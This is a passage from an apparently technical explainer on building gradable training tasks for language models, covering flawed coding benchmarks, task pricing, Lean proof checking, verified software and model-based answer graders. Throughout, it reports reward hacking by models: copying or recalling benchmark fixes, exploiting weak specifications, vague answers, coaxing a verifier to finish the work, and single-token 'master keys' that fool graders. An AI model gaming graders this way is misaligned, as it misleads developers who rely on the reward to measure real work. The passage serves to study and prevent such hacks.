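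In training, a task with an unguessable function name usually gives every attempt a zero, which wastes computing. The result is worse if the model knows the name from memory, because it is then rewarded for recall. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. Models can also find the answer in the environment. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

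Some of these faults are easy to fix. Badertdinov and colleagues supply the names and signatures that the tests expect, so a developer can add them to the problem description. They also had a model flag tasks that were likely to be faulty. In a sample of 60 tasks, Google's Gemini solved 34% of the unflagged tasks within three attempts but only 4% of the flagged ones.

Tests can also be correct and still measure too little. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for the maintainers' strictness. After this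 adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Averaged over five models, the success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgment than by the tests.

The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which tests do not measure. But they rejected others because the patch broke other code or did not fix the problem, which the tests should have caught. METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises after a review, and because the newest model in the study dates from late 2025. A training reward based on tests alone therefore gives the same credit to a patch that a maintainer would accept and to one that a maintainer would reject.

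### What developers pay for tasks

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build training environments, at newer AI labs and at leading labs. Their sources agreed that mathematics and coding came first and that coding remains in heavy demand. One thought mathematics might be shrinking, and another said mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other abilities less. The main growth is in office work, such as filing an expense report, building a pivot table or updating customer records.

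Companies make office work gradable by building copies of the software it uses. For example, a model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates on a replica of Airbnb. Since the builders control the listings, a program can check the answer. One founder expected such tasks to multiply because AI labs look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". These replicas extend the supply of gradable tasks well beyond mathematics and code, but mainly to office tasks with a definite right result.

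The interviewees gave these prices:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000; $20,000 for rare, complex software tasks |
| A replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

Simple website replicas cost about $20,000 each, according to Kourabi and Patel, who say that OpenAI has bought hundreds. They also believe that buyers have acquired failed start-ups just for their private code, which the buyers can turn into coding tasks that no competitor has.

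Extracting tasks from public code is much cheaper. Badertdinov and colleagues put the cost of the model calls for installing projects at about $1,900 in total, or six cents per finished task. Building the containers also took some 26,400 hours of computing. Buyers pay hundreds of dollars more for quality and for tasks in areas that public code doesn't cover. Interviewees said resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality, and that it takes many rounds of revision. Several wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, which shows the buyer that the task is possible. The main obstacle to growth was managing the contractors who write the tasks, including making sure they don't hand the work to a language model.

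Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay more. They work at Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They compare the price of a task with the cost of the computing that a developer spends on it:

- 500,000 tokens per attempt × $15 per million tokens = $7.50 per attempt
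- $7.50 × 64 attempts = $480 per task per training run
- $480 × 5 runs = $2,400 over the life of the task

One forecast from August 2025 was that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The reasoning was that if a task uses $2,400 of computing, buying a poor task for $100 to save money would waste most of that computing. The prices Barber and Denain report are mostly below the forecast.

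All three inputs to the $480 estimate are open to question. Erdil and colleagues forecast the 500,000 tokens by applying fivefold yearly growth to the 100,000 they saw at the time. With 100,000 tokens, a run costs $96. They took the figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's published run for R1-Zero used 16 per question, which would reduce $480 to $120. The $15 is the price customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4. It measures what a developer gives up by training instead of selling, provided that customers would have bought that capacity, and the computing itself may cost less.

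The argument also depends on models learning much less from cheap tasks. OpenSWE is a partial counterexample. Its environments cost about $20 each to build, and models kept improving as Fu and colleagues added training data from them. But selecting tasks of suitable difficulty also helped, and that selection accounted for nearly 40% of the project's cost.

Tasks still cost much less than computing. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

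### How much other work could become training tasks

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, estimated how feasible it would be to build training environments for the whole American economy. They took 17,951 task descriptions from O*NET, a US database of what people do in 894 occupations, and had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rate each one. The model first decided whether the task needs a physical body. If so, the task scored zero, which happened to 43.9% of those rated. The model then scored the others from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

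- how objectively someone can verify the result
- how cheaply software can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information is available in digital form
- how little the task varies from case to case
- how few decisions depend on earlier ones
- how quick and specific the feedback is
- how easily a program can operate the tools
- how concrete the output is

The RL Feasibility Index rescales the average of the eight scores, S, to run from 0 to 100:

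index = (S − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by each task's importance. Among occupational groups, computer and mathematical occupations scored highest at 56.1, followed by office and administrative support at 53.2 and business and finance at 50.4. Construction scored lowest at 7.6. The highest-scoring individual occupations were clerical, led by data entry keyers at 76.1 and proofreaders at 75.5.

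Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also compared their index with an older measure of how much time language models could save in each job. Chief executives and musicians ranked high on the older measure but low on their index. With physical tasks excluded, writers, editors and physicists did too. In these jobs a model can already help, but the results are hard to verify or the setting is hard to simulate. Across all non-physical tasks, verification averaged 5.2 out of 10, and only variation between cases scored lower, at 4.4.

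The index measures how feasible a language model judged training on these tasks to be. Nobody trained a model on them to see whether it improved. Two other language models ranked the occupations in nearly the same order, with correlations of about 0.97, but all three followed the same instructions and could share the same mistakes. The models also had to count methods that might plausibly work within five years, including grading by judge models and rubrics, so a high score does not mean that a program could grade the task today.

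The index weights all its criteria equally, so it is only a loose guide to verifiability. A task with the lowest possible verification score and an 8 on everything else would average 7.1 and receive an index of 68, above the mean for computer and mathematical work. Mental health counselors scored slightly above the median occupation, although the paper gives the results of psychotherapy as an example of something professionals dispute.

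## Machine-checked proofs and the translation of mathematics into formal language

An answer matcher checks only the final answer of a solution. It would give full marks for simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, although the method is invalid. On contest problems, a model can work out a few small cases, guess the pattern and give the right number without showing that the pattern continues. Proof problems have no final answer to match, and the DeepSeek-R1 team left them out of its training data.

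*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still frequently write invalid proofs and often judge flawed proofs to be correct. To grade the whole argument, developers can have the model write its proofs in a formal language, so that a program can check every step, or they can train a second model to find mistakes in proofs written in ordinary language.

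### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. Leonardo de Moura started the project in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck": mathematicians rely on far more results than they could check themselves.

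de Moura introduces Lean with the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. In words, an odd number n has the form 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Its square is 4k² + 4k + 1, which equals 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, so it has the same form. One way to write this in Lean is:

```
def IsOdd (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_square (n : ℕ) : IsOdd n → IsOdd (n * n) := by
  intro ⟨k, hk⟩
  exists 2 * k * k + 2 * k
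  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The first line defines "odd": n is odd if there exists (∃) a k with n = 2k + 1. The next line states the theorem, and everything after `by` is the proof. The command `intro` takes an odd n and names the k that comes with it. `exists` supplies the number that should show n × n is odd, `rw` replaces n with 2k + 1, and `ring` does the algebra. If the `exists` line gave a wrong number, `ring` would fail and Lean would reject the proof.

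In Lean, commands such as `ring` are programs that fill in missing proof steps. Lean expands the whole proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one, so a bug in `ring` cannot let a false theorem through. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because the checker rejects any nonsensical step a model invents, and the model has to try again.

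The main advantage of Lean for training is that it can check a proof without an answer key. A task consists of a formal statement, and Lean checks a proof of an unsolved problem the same way it checks a proof of a textbook exercise. The drawback is that Lean also rejects correct arguments if the model leaves out a step or gets the syntax wrong.

### Turning ordinary problems into formal ones

Lean's main library, Mathlib, is the obvious place to look for formal statements. Slides from the project itself, Lean (2026), count more than 270,000 formalized theorems by over 750 contributors. But people wrote Mathlib as a foundation for other work, and it contains few contest-style problems. Ordinary language has many more, so developers use autoformalization, in which a model translates mathematics into a formal language. To make a training task, it has to translate only the statement, because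 finding the proof is the exercise. A typical pipeline works like this:

1. A language model translates the problem into Lean, often several times, since the versions will differ.
2. Lean compiles each version. This catches bad syntax, undefined terms and category mistakes such as adding a number to a triangle.
3. A judge model or a person checks whether the formal statement means the same as the original.
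4. A prover, the model in training, tries to prove the statement and also tries to prove its negation.
5. Training reinforces the attempts that Lean accepts, and the improved prover returns to the statements it could not settle.

Problems that ask for a number need an extra step, because "find the smallest n with this property" is not a statement anyone can prove. It has to become a statement such as "the smallest such n is 12", so someone must supply the 12 or a model must guess it.

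If the prover proves a statement's negation, the statement is false, which for a textbook problem is usually a sign of a bad translation. The disproof is still useful for training because Lean has checked it. Most other mistranslated problems are useful too, because Lean grades them correctly even though they differ from the intended ones. The loss is mainly wasted computing, especially when the mistranslated problem is so easy that every attempt succeeds. A mistranslation is much more serious when someone relies on the proof to establish the original theorem.

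### Statements that compile but mean something else

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. According to the twin prime conjecture, there are infinitely many, so beyond any number n there must be another pair. A careless translation might read:

```
theorem twin_primes : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ,
    p > n → (Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)) := by
  intro n
  exact ⟨n, fun h => absurd h (lt_irrefl n)⟩
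```

The statement compiles and looks right at a glance, but the arrow means "if ... then". It therefore requires only a p such that, *if* p is greater than n, then p and p + 2 are prime. An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the proof uses p = n, which is not greater than n. The correct translation has "and" (∧) in place of the arrow, and the short proof no longer works for it.

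Mistakes in translation can also turn a true theorem into a false statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The faulty version compiles, but nobody could prove it, because it lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

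A program can misrepresent a theorem in other ways. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) shows that one line of code can redefine the plus sign as multiplication, after which Lean accepts "1 + 0 = 0". The standard checking commands display the theorem without warning. Rute also mentions that anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions placed before the theorem. Lean's keyword `sorry` lets a writer leave a gap in a proof, and any theorem that depends on the gap is unproved, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out.

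Several methods help to catch mistranslations. In back-translation, a model that sees only the Lean code translates it back into English, and a judge model compares the result with the original. A literal back-translation of the twin prime example would contain the odd phrase "if p is greater than n". But a model that recognizes the conjecture might write the statement the author apparently intended, which would hide the mistake. A judge model can also compare the Lean code directly with the original, but it may overlook the mistaken arrow in the code.

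Attempted disproof works well on false statements. For example, any prover that tries small numbers will find the zeros in the Fermat example. It cannot catch the twin prime mistake, because that statement is true, but a two-line proof of a famous conjecture is a warning sign. Reviewers can also test the definitions by proving simple facts that should follow from them, such as that 7 is odd and 8 is not.

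If people have already checked a formal statement, a program can check whether a submitted proof proves that same statement. Comparator, a tool listed on Reservoir, Lean's package index, tests whether a proof establishes a fixed "challenge" statement using only permitted axioms. This catches redefined symbols and hidden assumptions, provided that the challenge statement is right.

A person still has to review the formal statement of what is to be proved. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human work went into statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of review. This review is quick for a short theorem but can mean auditing a thousand lines for a full cryptographic protocol. The team still found it much easier than checking the arguments in the original paper by hand.

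Formal statements in research mathematics can be far longer. Xena cites a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The meaning of the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and he considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. A mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the classification false and therefore unprovable. That reasoning fails for mistakes that make a statement trivial, as in the twin prime example.

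The kernel can also have bugs, and Lean's developers published a report on one in August 2026. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet on whether models trained against Lean will learn to exploit such bugs. Exploiting them is harder when a second, independently written kernel checks the same proof, which Comparator allows.

### From AlphaProof to general-purpose models

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the first to show that autoformalization could supply problems for training. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a version of the Gemini language model translated about a million problems, from middle school to Olympiad level, into Lean. The training set grew to about 80 million formal problems. AlphaProof then trained by reinforcement learning, with Lean checking its attempted proofs.

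For the hardest problems, AlphaProof used a second stage called test-time reinforcement learning, in which it generated many variants of a problem and trained on them before returning to the original. This helps with problems the model otherwise never solves, because some variants are easy enough to solve and what the model learns from them may carry over. In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students.

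Other groups published their own provers over the next year and a half. Kimina-Prover applied reinforcement learning to a large reasoning model, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to break a theorem into smaller goals to prove separately. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes Goedel-Prover, which began from the proofs in Mathlib. Goedel-Prover beat an earlier DeepSeek-Prover by nearly eight percentage points with a smaller model, and made up to 25,600 attempts at its hardest problems. This brute-force approach works only because Lean can identify a correct proof among the attempts.

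Seed-Prover 1.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench, a set of university-level competition problems. It also solved 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, had already reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

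In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its general-purpose models had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long, and mathematicians expected a formal version to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents finished it in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a person. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Much of the length comes from background theory that Wiles could cite but that nobody had formalized.

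The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of how all the statements depend on one another. An agent could then choose one statement and prove it while others worked on other statements. The finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems and took about six billion output tokens, or some 200,000 per theorem. Comparator confirmed that the final statement matches Mathlib's. In November, Anthropic researchers repeated the work in 30 hours.

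A large formalization adds to the supply of gradable tasks. Each of its intermediate theorems is a potential training task, with a precise statement and a proof that shows it can be done. Its new definitions also make it possible to state problems in areas that Lean did not cover before.

### Grading proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematicians write in ordinary language, as do most models, and a model can learn to grade such proofs directly. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs and had a DeepSeek model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the attempts: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The team then trained a verifier to read a proof, describe its problems and predict the score. Apart from a check on format, the verifier earned

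1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

This reward had a loophole, because the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while reporting mistakes that it had made up. The team therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

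The verifier's scores then served as rewards for a proof-writing model. That model also had to grade its own work, and the reward was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

A worthless proof earns the model 0.24 if its self-assessment rates the proof as worthless and accurately describes the flaw, but nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1, so the best strategy is to find and fix mistakes before submitting.

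As the proofs improved, their remaining errors became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labeling. The verifier analyzed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on each problem the verifier reported. If enough analyses with the lowest score held up, the proof got that score. If no reported problem held up, it got a 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were dropped from the dataset. This procedure completely replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

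Using a large amount of computation, the resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these results. The search for each problem began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses in the first round. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

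Repeated checks help greatly if their errors are independent. A flawed proof with a 90% chance of passing any one check would pass 64 independent checks only about once in 850 cases. But the same model performs every check, so it could miss the same kind of mistake each time. Lean does not have this weakness when checking the steps of a proof, though its users can misstate the theorem when formalizing it. A grader of ordinary proofs avoids that risk because it reads the original problem.

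| | Lean | Trained grader of ordinary proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Bad attempts accepted | Almost none, but the formal statement may differ from the intended one | Proofs with errors that the grader does not recognize |
| Good attempts rejected | Correct arguments with gaps or faulty code | Correct proofs in which the grader imagines a mistake |
| Cost | Writing out every step, and sometimes the background theory | Expert labels at first, then many model-written analyses per proof |
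| Coverage | Fields whose definitions exist in formal language | Any mathematics that people can write down |

Under long training, a learned grader also has the usual weakness of reward models, which a sound kernel does not share, so Shao and colleagues retrained theirs in every round. (A third option, scoring an attempt by how probable it makes a known proof, needs a written proof for every problem.)

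### Formal proofs in late 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems the company had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. Checking a result then costs more than producing it, since a specialist may need weeks or months to referee a difficult paper.

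About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Leech and colleagues put the share of complete formal proofs at 42%, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third.

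OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, none of which had Lean code. Another 14 needed repairs, which is normal for research mathematics. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect mismatches.

A more recent result also has a gap between its papers and its formal proof. In December, OpenAI posted a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must be the standard one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to settle the conjecture. The six accompanying papers also state that there are infinitely many such spaces, which the Lean theorem does not cover.

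Whole fields of mathematics are becoming available in formal language. Quanta Magazine describes four projects that the start-up Axiom Math announced within about a week in November. They include the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and the Stacks Project, an enormous textbook of algebraic geometry. While formalizing the classification, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Outside experts were satisfied with the work. They had been much less impressed in May, when Meta published formal versions of 26 textbooks that turned out to be full of mistakes.

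Large proofs can also take a lot of computing power to check. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Training tasks are usually far smaller, but a developer training on research-level theorems needs computing power to check proofs as well as to generate them.

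### Verified software and weak specifications

Proof assistants can also check software. A programmer writes a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, and then proves that the program meets it for every possible input. A test suite covers only the inputs somebody thought of. The traditional obstacle to such proofs was labor. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

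Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs, produced with the company Theorem, for 123 open-source libraries. The project avoided writing specifications by reusing fuzz tests, small programs that call a library with random data to see whether it crashes. As Lim, Tu and colleagues explain in *Pre-QED* (2026), a program converts each fuzz test into the theorem that the compiled code ends normally on every input below 64 megabytes, without memory errors or failed internal checks. Claude then writes a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Rocq's kernel checks the proof, so nobody needs to read it, and a typical one has about 600,000 lines.

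The work covered 239 fuzz tests and found hundreds of bugs. When Claude found a bug, it could repair the library and prove the theorem for the repaired version. This made reward hacking possible, since a program that does nothing never crashes. The project therefore penalized changes to the code, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affects, and logged all changes for auditing.

The theorems cover only what the fuzz tests do, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running one thread at a time. Lim and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a small library that reads data in chunks. When a caller asks for too many bytes, the code limits the request to the total size of the data instead of the amount that remains. With 64 bytes of data and two requests for 40 bytes, the second request starts at byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end. The fuzz test reads only once,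 so the proof that it never crashes is correct even though the library has a serious bug.

As a remedy, they propose tests that can make any sequence of calls the library's rules allow, so a proof would cover every well-behaved program that uses the library. They have built such tests for 29 libraries. The proofs are harder because they must handle arbitrarily long sequences of calls, and the team has released the tests with the proofs left as open challenges.

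A weak specification does more damage in training, because training rewards the model for exploiting it. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. To rule that out, the specification must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

Tan trained models to write verified programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in checker. The pass rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. The checker worked as intended throughout, but many of the programs exploited gaps in the specifications instead of solving the task. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work using the checker's messages. On the remaining tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because the tasks and the training method both changed, the difference between the two results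 does not measure how much of the first gain was spurious.

Professional software verifiers report the same shift in where the difficulty lies. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and to models of the surrounding system. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but independent projects have divided the work similarly. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, verified parts of a widely used compression library. Over 1,595 sessions, agents wrote the proofs while people kept control of the specifications.

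Specifications can be produced in bulk from existing code. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, a tool reads a program written in Rocq and generates the theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. It can then grade a model's translation and proof without human help. Theorem argues that many new software features are modifications of old ones, so their specifications could follow from those of the existing code. This could supply many strictly graded programming tasks. The method needs a formal object to start from, which software and mathematics provide. It would not work for a legal brief or a business strategy, because nobody has a formal definition of what would make one good.

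## Rewards that compare an answer with a reference answer

Few questions in economics, chemistry or law can be stated in a formal language, but many have a correct answer that an examiner or textbook author has written down. The difficulty is recognizing that answer when it is worded differently. Suppose the question is what happens when a central bank sells government bonds, and the reference answer is "reduces the money supply". The answer "it takes money out of circulation" is also right, but an exact-match check gives it 0. Counting shared words would be worse, because the wrong answer "increases the money supply" shares three of its four words with the reference.

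Programmers can write rules that ignore capital letters or treat 8/5 and 1.6 as equal, but they cannot list every paraphrase. Rules miss many correct answers even in mathematics. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5% of the rejected answers, were right, and a manual check of 200 of those 87,000 found one mistake. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

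These rejections waste training problems. Early in one training run, the checker rejected every attempt at 50% of the problems, while the language models rejected every attempt at only 35%. The model learned nothing from the 15% that made up the difference, because all its attempts received zero reward. Many of these were hard problems that it had just managed to solve.

Rule-based checkers do much worse outside mathematics. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) had people mark a small sample of answers and measured how well different rewards separated the right ones from the wrong ones. On their scale, 1 means every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. A rule-based checker scored 0.95 on mathematics and 0.61 on general questions.

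### Using a model to compare the answers

One remedy is to give a language model the question, the reference answer and the attempted answer, and ask whether the two answers match. This is easier than grading without a reference, because the grader does not have to be able to answer the question.

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ExamQA, a set of 638,000 college-level exam questions from China in 48 subjects, most commonly basic medicine, law and economics. Su and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options, so that the model had to write its own answer, and translated everything into English. The grader sees only the last line of each attempt, where the model states its conclusion, and must reply yes or no.

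The reward can be the reply itself, 1 or 0, or it can reflect how confident the grader is:

reward = P(yes) ÷ [P(yes) + P(no)]

If the grader gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the attempt earns 0.75.

To test whether such grades are reliable, Su and colleagues measured how often two large models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, agreed with each other and with human graders. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the two models was above 0.87 on the exam questions. On 500 answers that people had also graded, kappa between each model and the human graders was about 0.83, and their verdicts matched 93% of the time. Agreement was lowest in the applied sciences, which include medicine and agriculture, at 0.73 for Qwen and 0.77 for GPT-4o.

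Running a 72-billion-parameter grader on every attempt takes a lot of compute, so the team trained a smaller one. A 7-billion-parameter model attempted 40,000 questions four times each during its own training, and the large Qwen model graded all 160,000 attempts. A second 7-billion-parameter model then learned to reproduce those verdicts without any human labels.

The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter model did on 6,000 held-out exam questions after different kinds of training. All the reinforcement learning runs used REINFORCE, a simpler update rule than GRPO.

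| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 15.0% |
| Imitating the reference answers | 23.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with exact matching | 24.2% |
| With the trained 7B verifier, yes or no | 27.3% |
| With the trained 7B verifier, confidence as reward | 31.2% |
| With the 72B grader, confidence as reward | 30.3% |
| With an ordinary 7B model as grader | 10.9% |

The last row shows that the small grader needs its special training. According to Su and colleagues, small general-purpose models often give correct answers a low probability of "yes", even when their final verdict would be right. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy with the trained verifier rose from 30.8% to 35.0%, while accuracy with exact matching fell from 26.2% to 16.9%.

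These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the model that graded the final test, Qwen2.5-72B, was also used to train the verifier. A model trained on the verifier's rewards may have picked up habits that Qwen2.5-72B tends to score highly. Other benchmarks, most of them with numerical or multiple-choice answers, give a more independent measure. In a set of runs with another update rule, training with the verifier scored higher than training with exact matching by 3.7 points on the exam questions, 2.3 points on three general benchmarks and 1.0 point on five mathematical ones.

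### How graders fail

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built two tests of graders that are given a reference answer. VerifyBench has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect attempt. VerifyBench-Hard has 1,000 attempts on which five strong models split three to two on whether the answer was correct. At least two people labeled each attempt.

| Grader | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
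|---|---|---|
| Calling every attempt wrong | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| math-verify (rules) | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| The 7B verifier of Su and colleagues | 94.0% | 72.2% |
| CompassVerifier-32B, trained for grading | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general reasoning model | 95.9% | 87.9% |

On ordinary cases, models judge answers far better than rules do. When the answer was a phrase instead of a number or an expression, math-verify was right only 51.6% of the time. On the hard set, GPT-4o and the 7B verifier did barely better than a program that rejects every answer. Yan and colleagues chose that set for its difficulty, so it is weak evidence of how often such cases come up. But they also found that larger models tended to accept wrong answers, which makes reward hacking more likely.

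Some of those answers have no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tried ten "master keys", such as a lone colon or the words "Thought process:", on graders that were given the reference answer. Some graders accepted them up to 80% of the time. The weakness affected large general models, including GPT-4o, and models built for grading. It explains the training run mentioned earlier in which nearly all of a model's outputs turned into one such phrase. The researchers also retrained graders to resist these inputs without losing accuracy on ordinary ones.

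Retraining a grader against known tricks still leaves subtler ones. *NOVER* (2025) compared several graders in training on general questions. When Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash graded with a lenient prompt, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to give vague answers that sounded acceptable, and its accuracy fell from 20.7% to 3.8%. A strict prompt made rewards so rare that a smaller model could not train at all. When the grader was a verifier trained for such questions, the model being trained learned to sketch the first steps and prompt the verifier to finish the calculation. The verifier then solved the problem itself and awarded the point.

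A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers therefore does not show how reliable it will be in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports the same pattern in mathematics, where model graders were more accurate than rules on fixed answers but easier to exploit. It recommends using rules where they work well and combining rules with a model elsewhere. It also finds that graders that only classify an answer are more robust than those that write out their reasoning.

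TinyV is a hybrid of this kind. The rules run first, and a small language model checks only the answers they reject, which limits both the computation needed and the number of its verdicts that the model being trained could exploit. This raised the pass rate by up to 10% on a set of problems with hard-to-check answers. Xu and colleagues also found that models trained only on easily checked answers did poorly on questions whose answers are hard to check, so discarding such questions, as many developers do, has a drawback.

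### Using the model's own probability as the reward

The second remedy computes the reward without a grader. The model writes its reasoning, the training program appends the reference answer, and the reward is the probability the model assigns to that answer. Good reasoning about bond sales should make the reference answer "reduces the money supply" likely.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, derive this reward from ordinary RLVR and call their method VeriFree. Let x be the question, z the model's reasoning, y its answer and y* the reference. The model first samples z and then y, and earns 1 if y equals y* and 0 otherwise. For a given piece of reasoning z, the average reward over all the answers the model might go on to give is

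Σ π(y | x, z) · [1 if y = y*, otherwise 0] = π(y* | x, z)

where the sum runs over every possible y, and π is the probability that the model assigns. All terms but one are zero, so the average reward is just the probability of the reference answer. Averaging over the reasoning as well gives the objective

J = average over z of π(y* | x, z)

VeriFree rewards reasoning by the probability that the model gives the reference answer after it. If only one string counts as correct, RLVR with exact matching maximizes the same quantity, but its training signal is noisier. If some reasoning leads to the reference answer 30% of the time, sampling an answer gives a reward of 1 or 0 by chance, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. VeriFree's reward also takes little compute, since the model can score a reference answer in a single pass without generating any text.

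Writing R for π(y* | x, z), the update for each attempt follows

R · [∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y* | x, z)]

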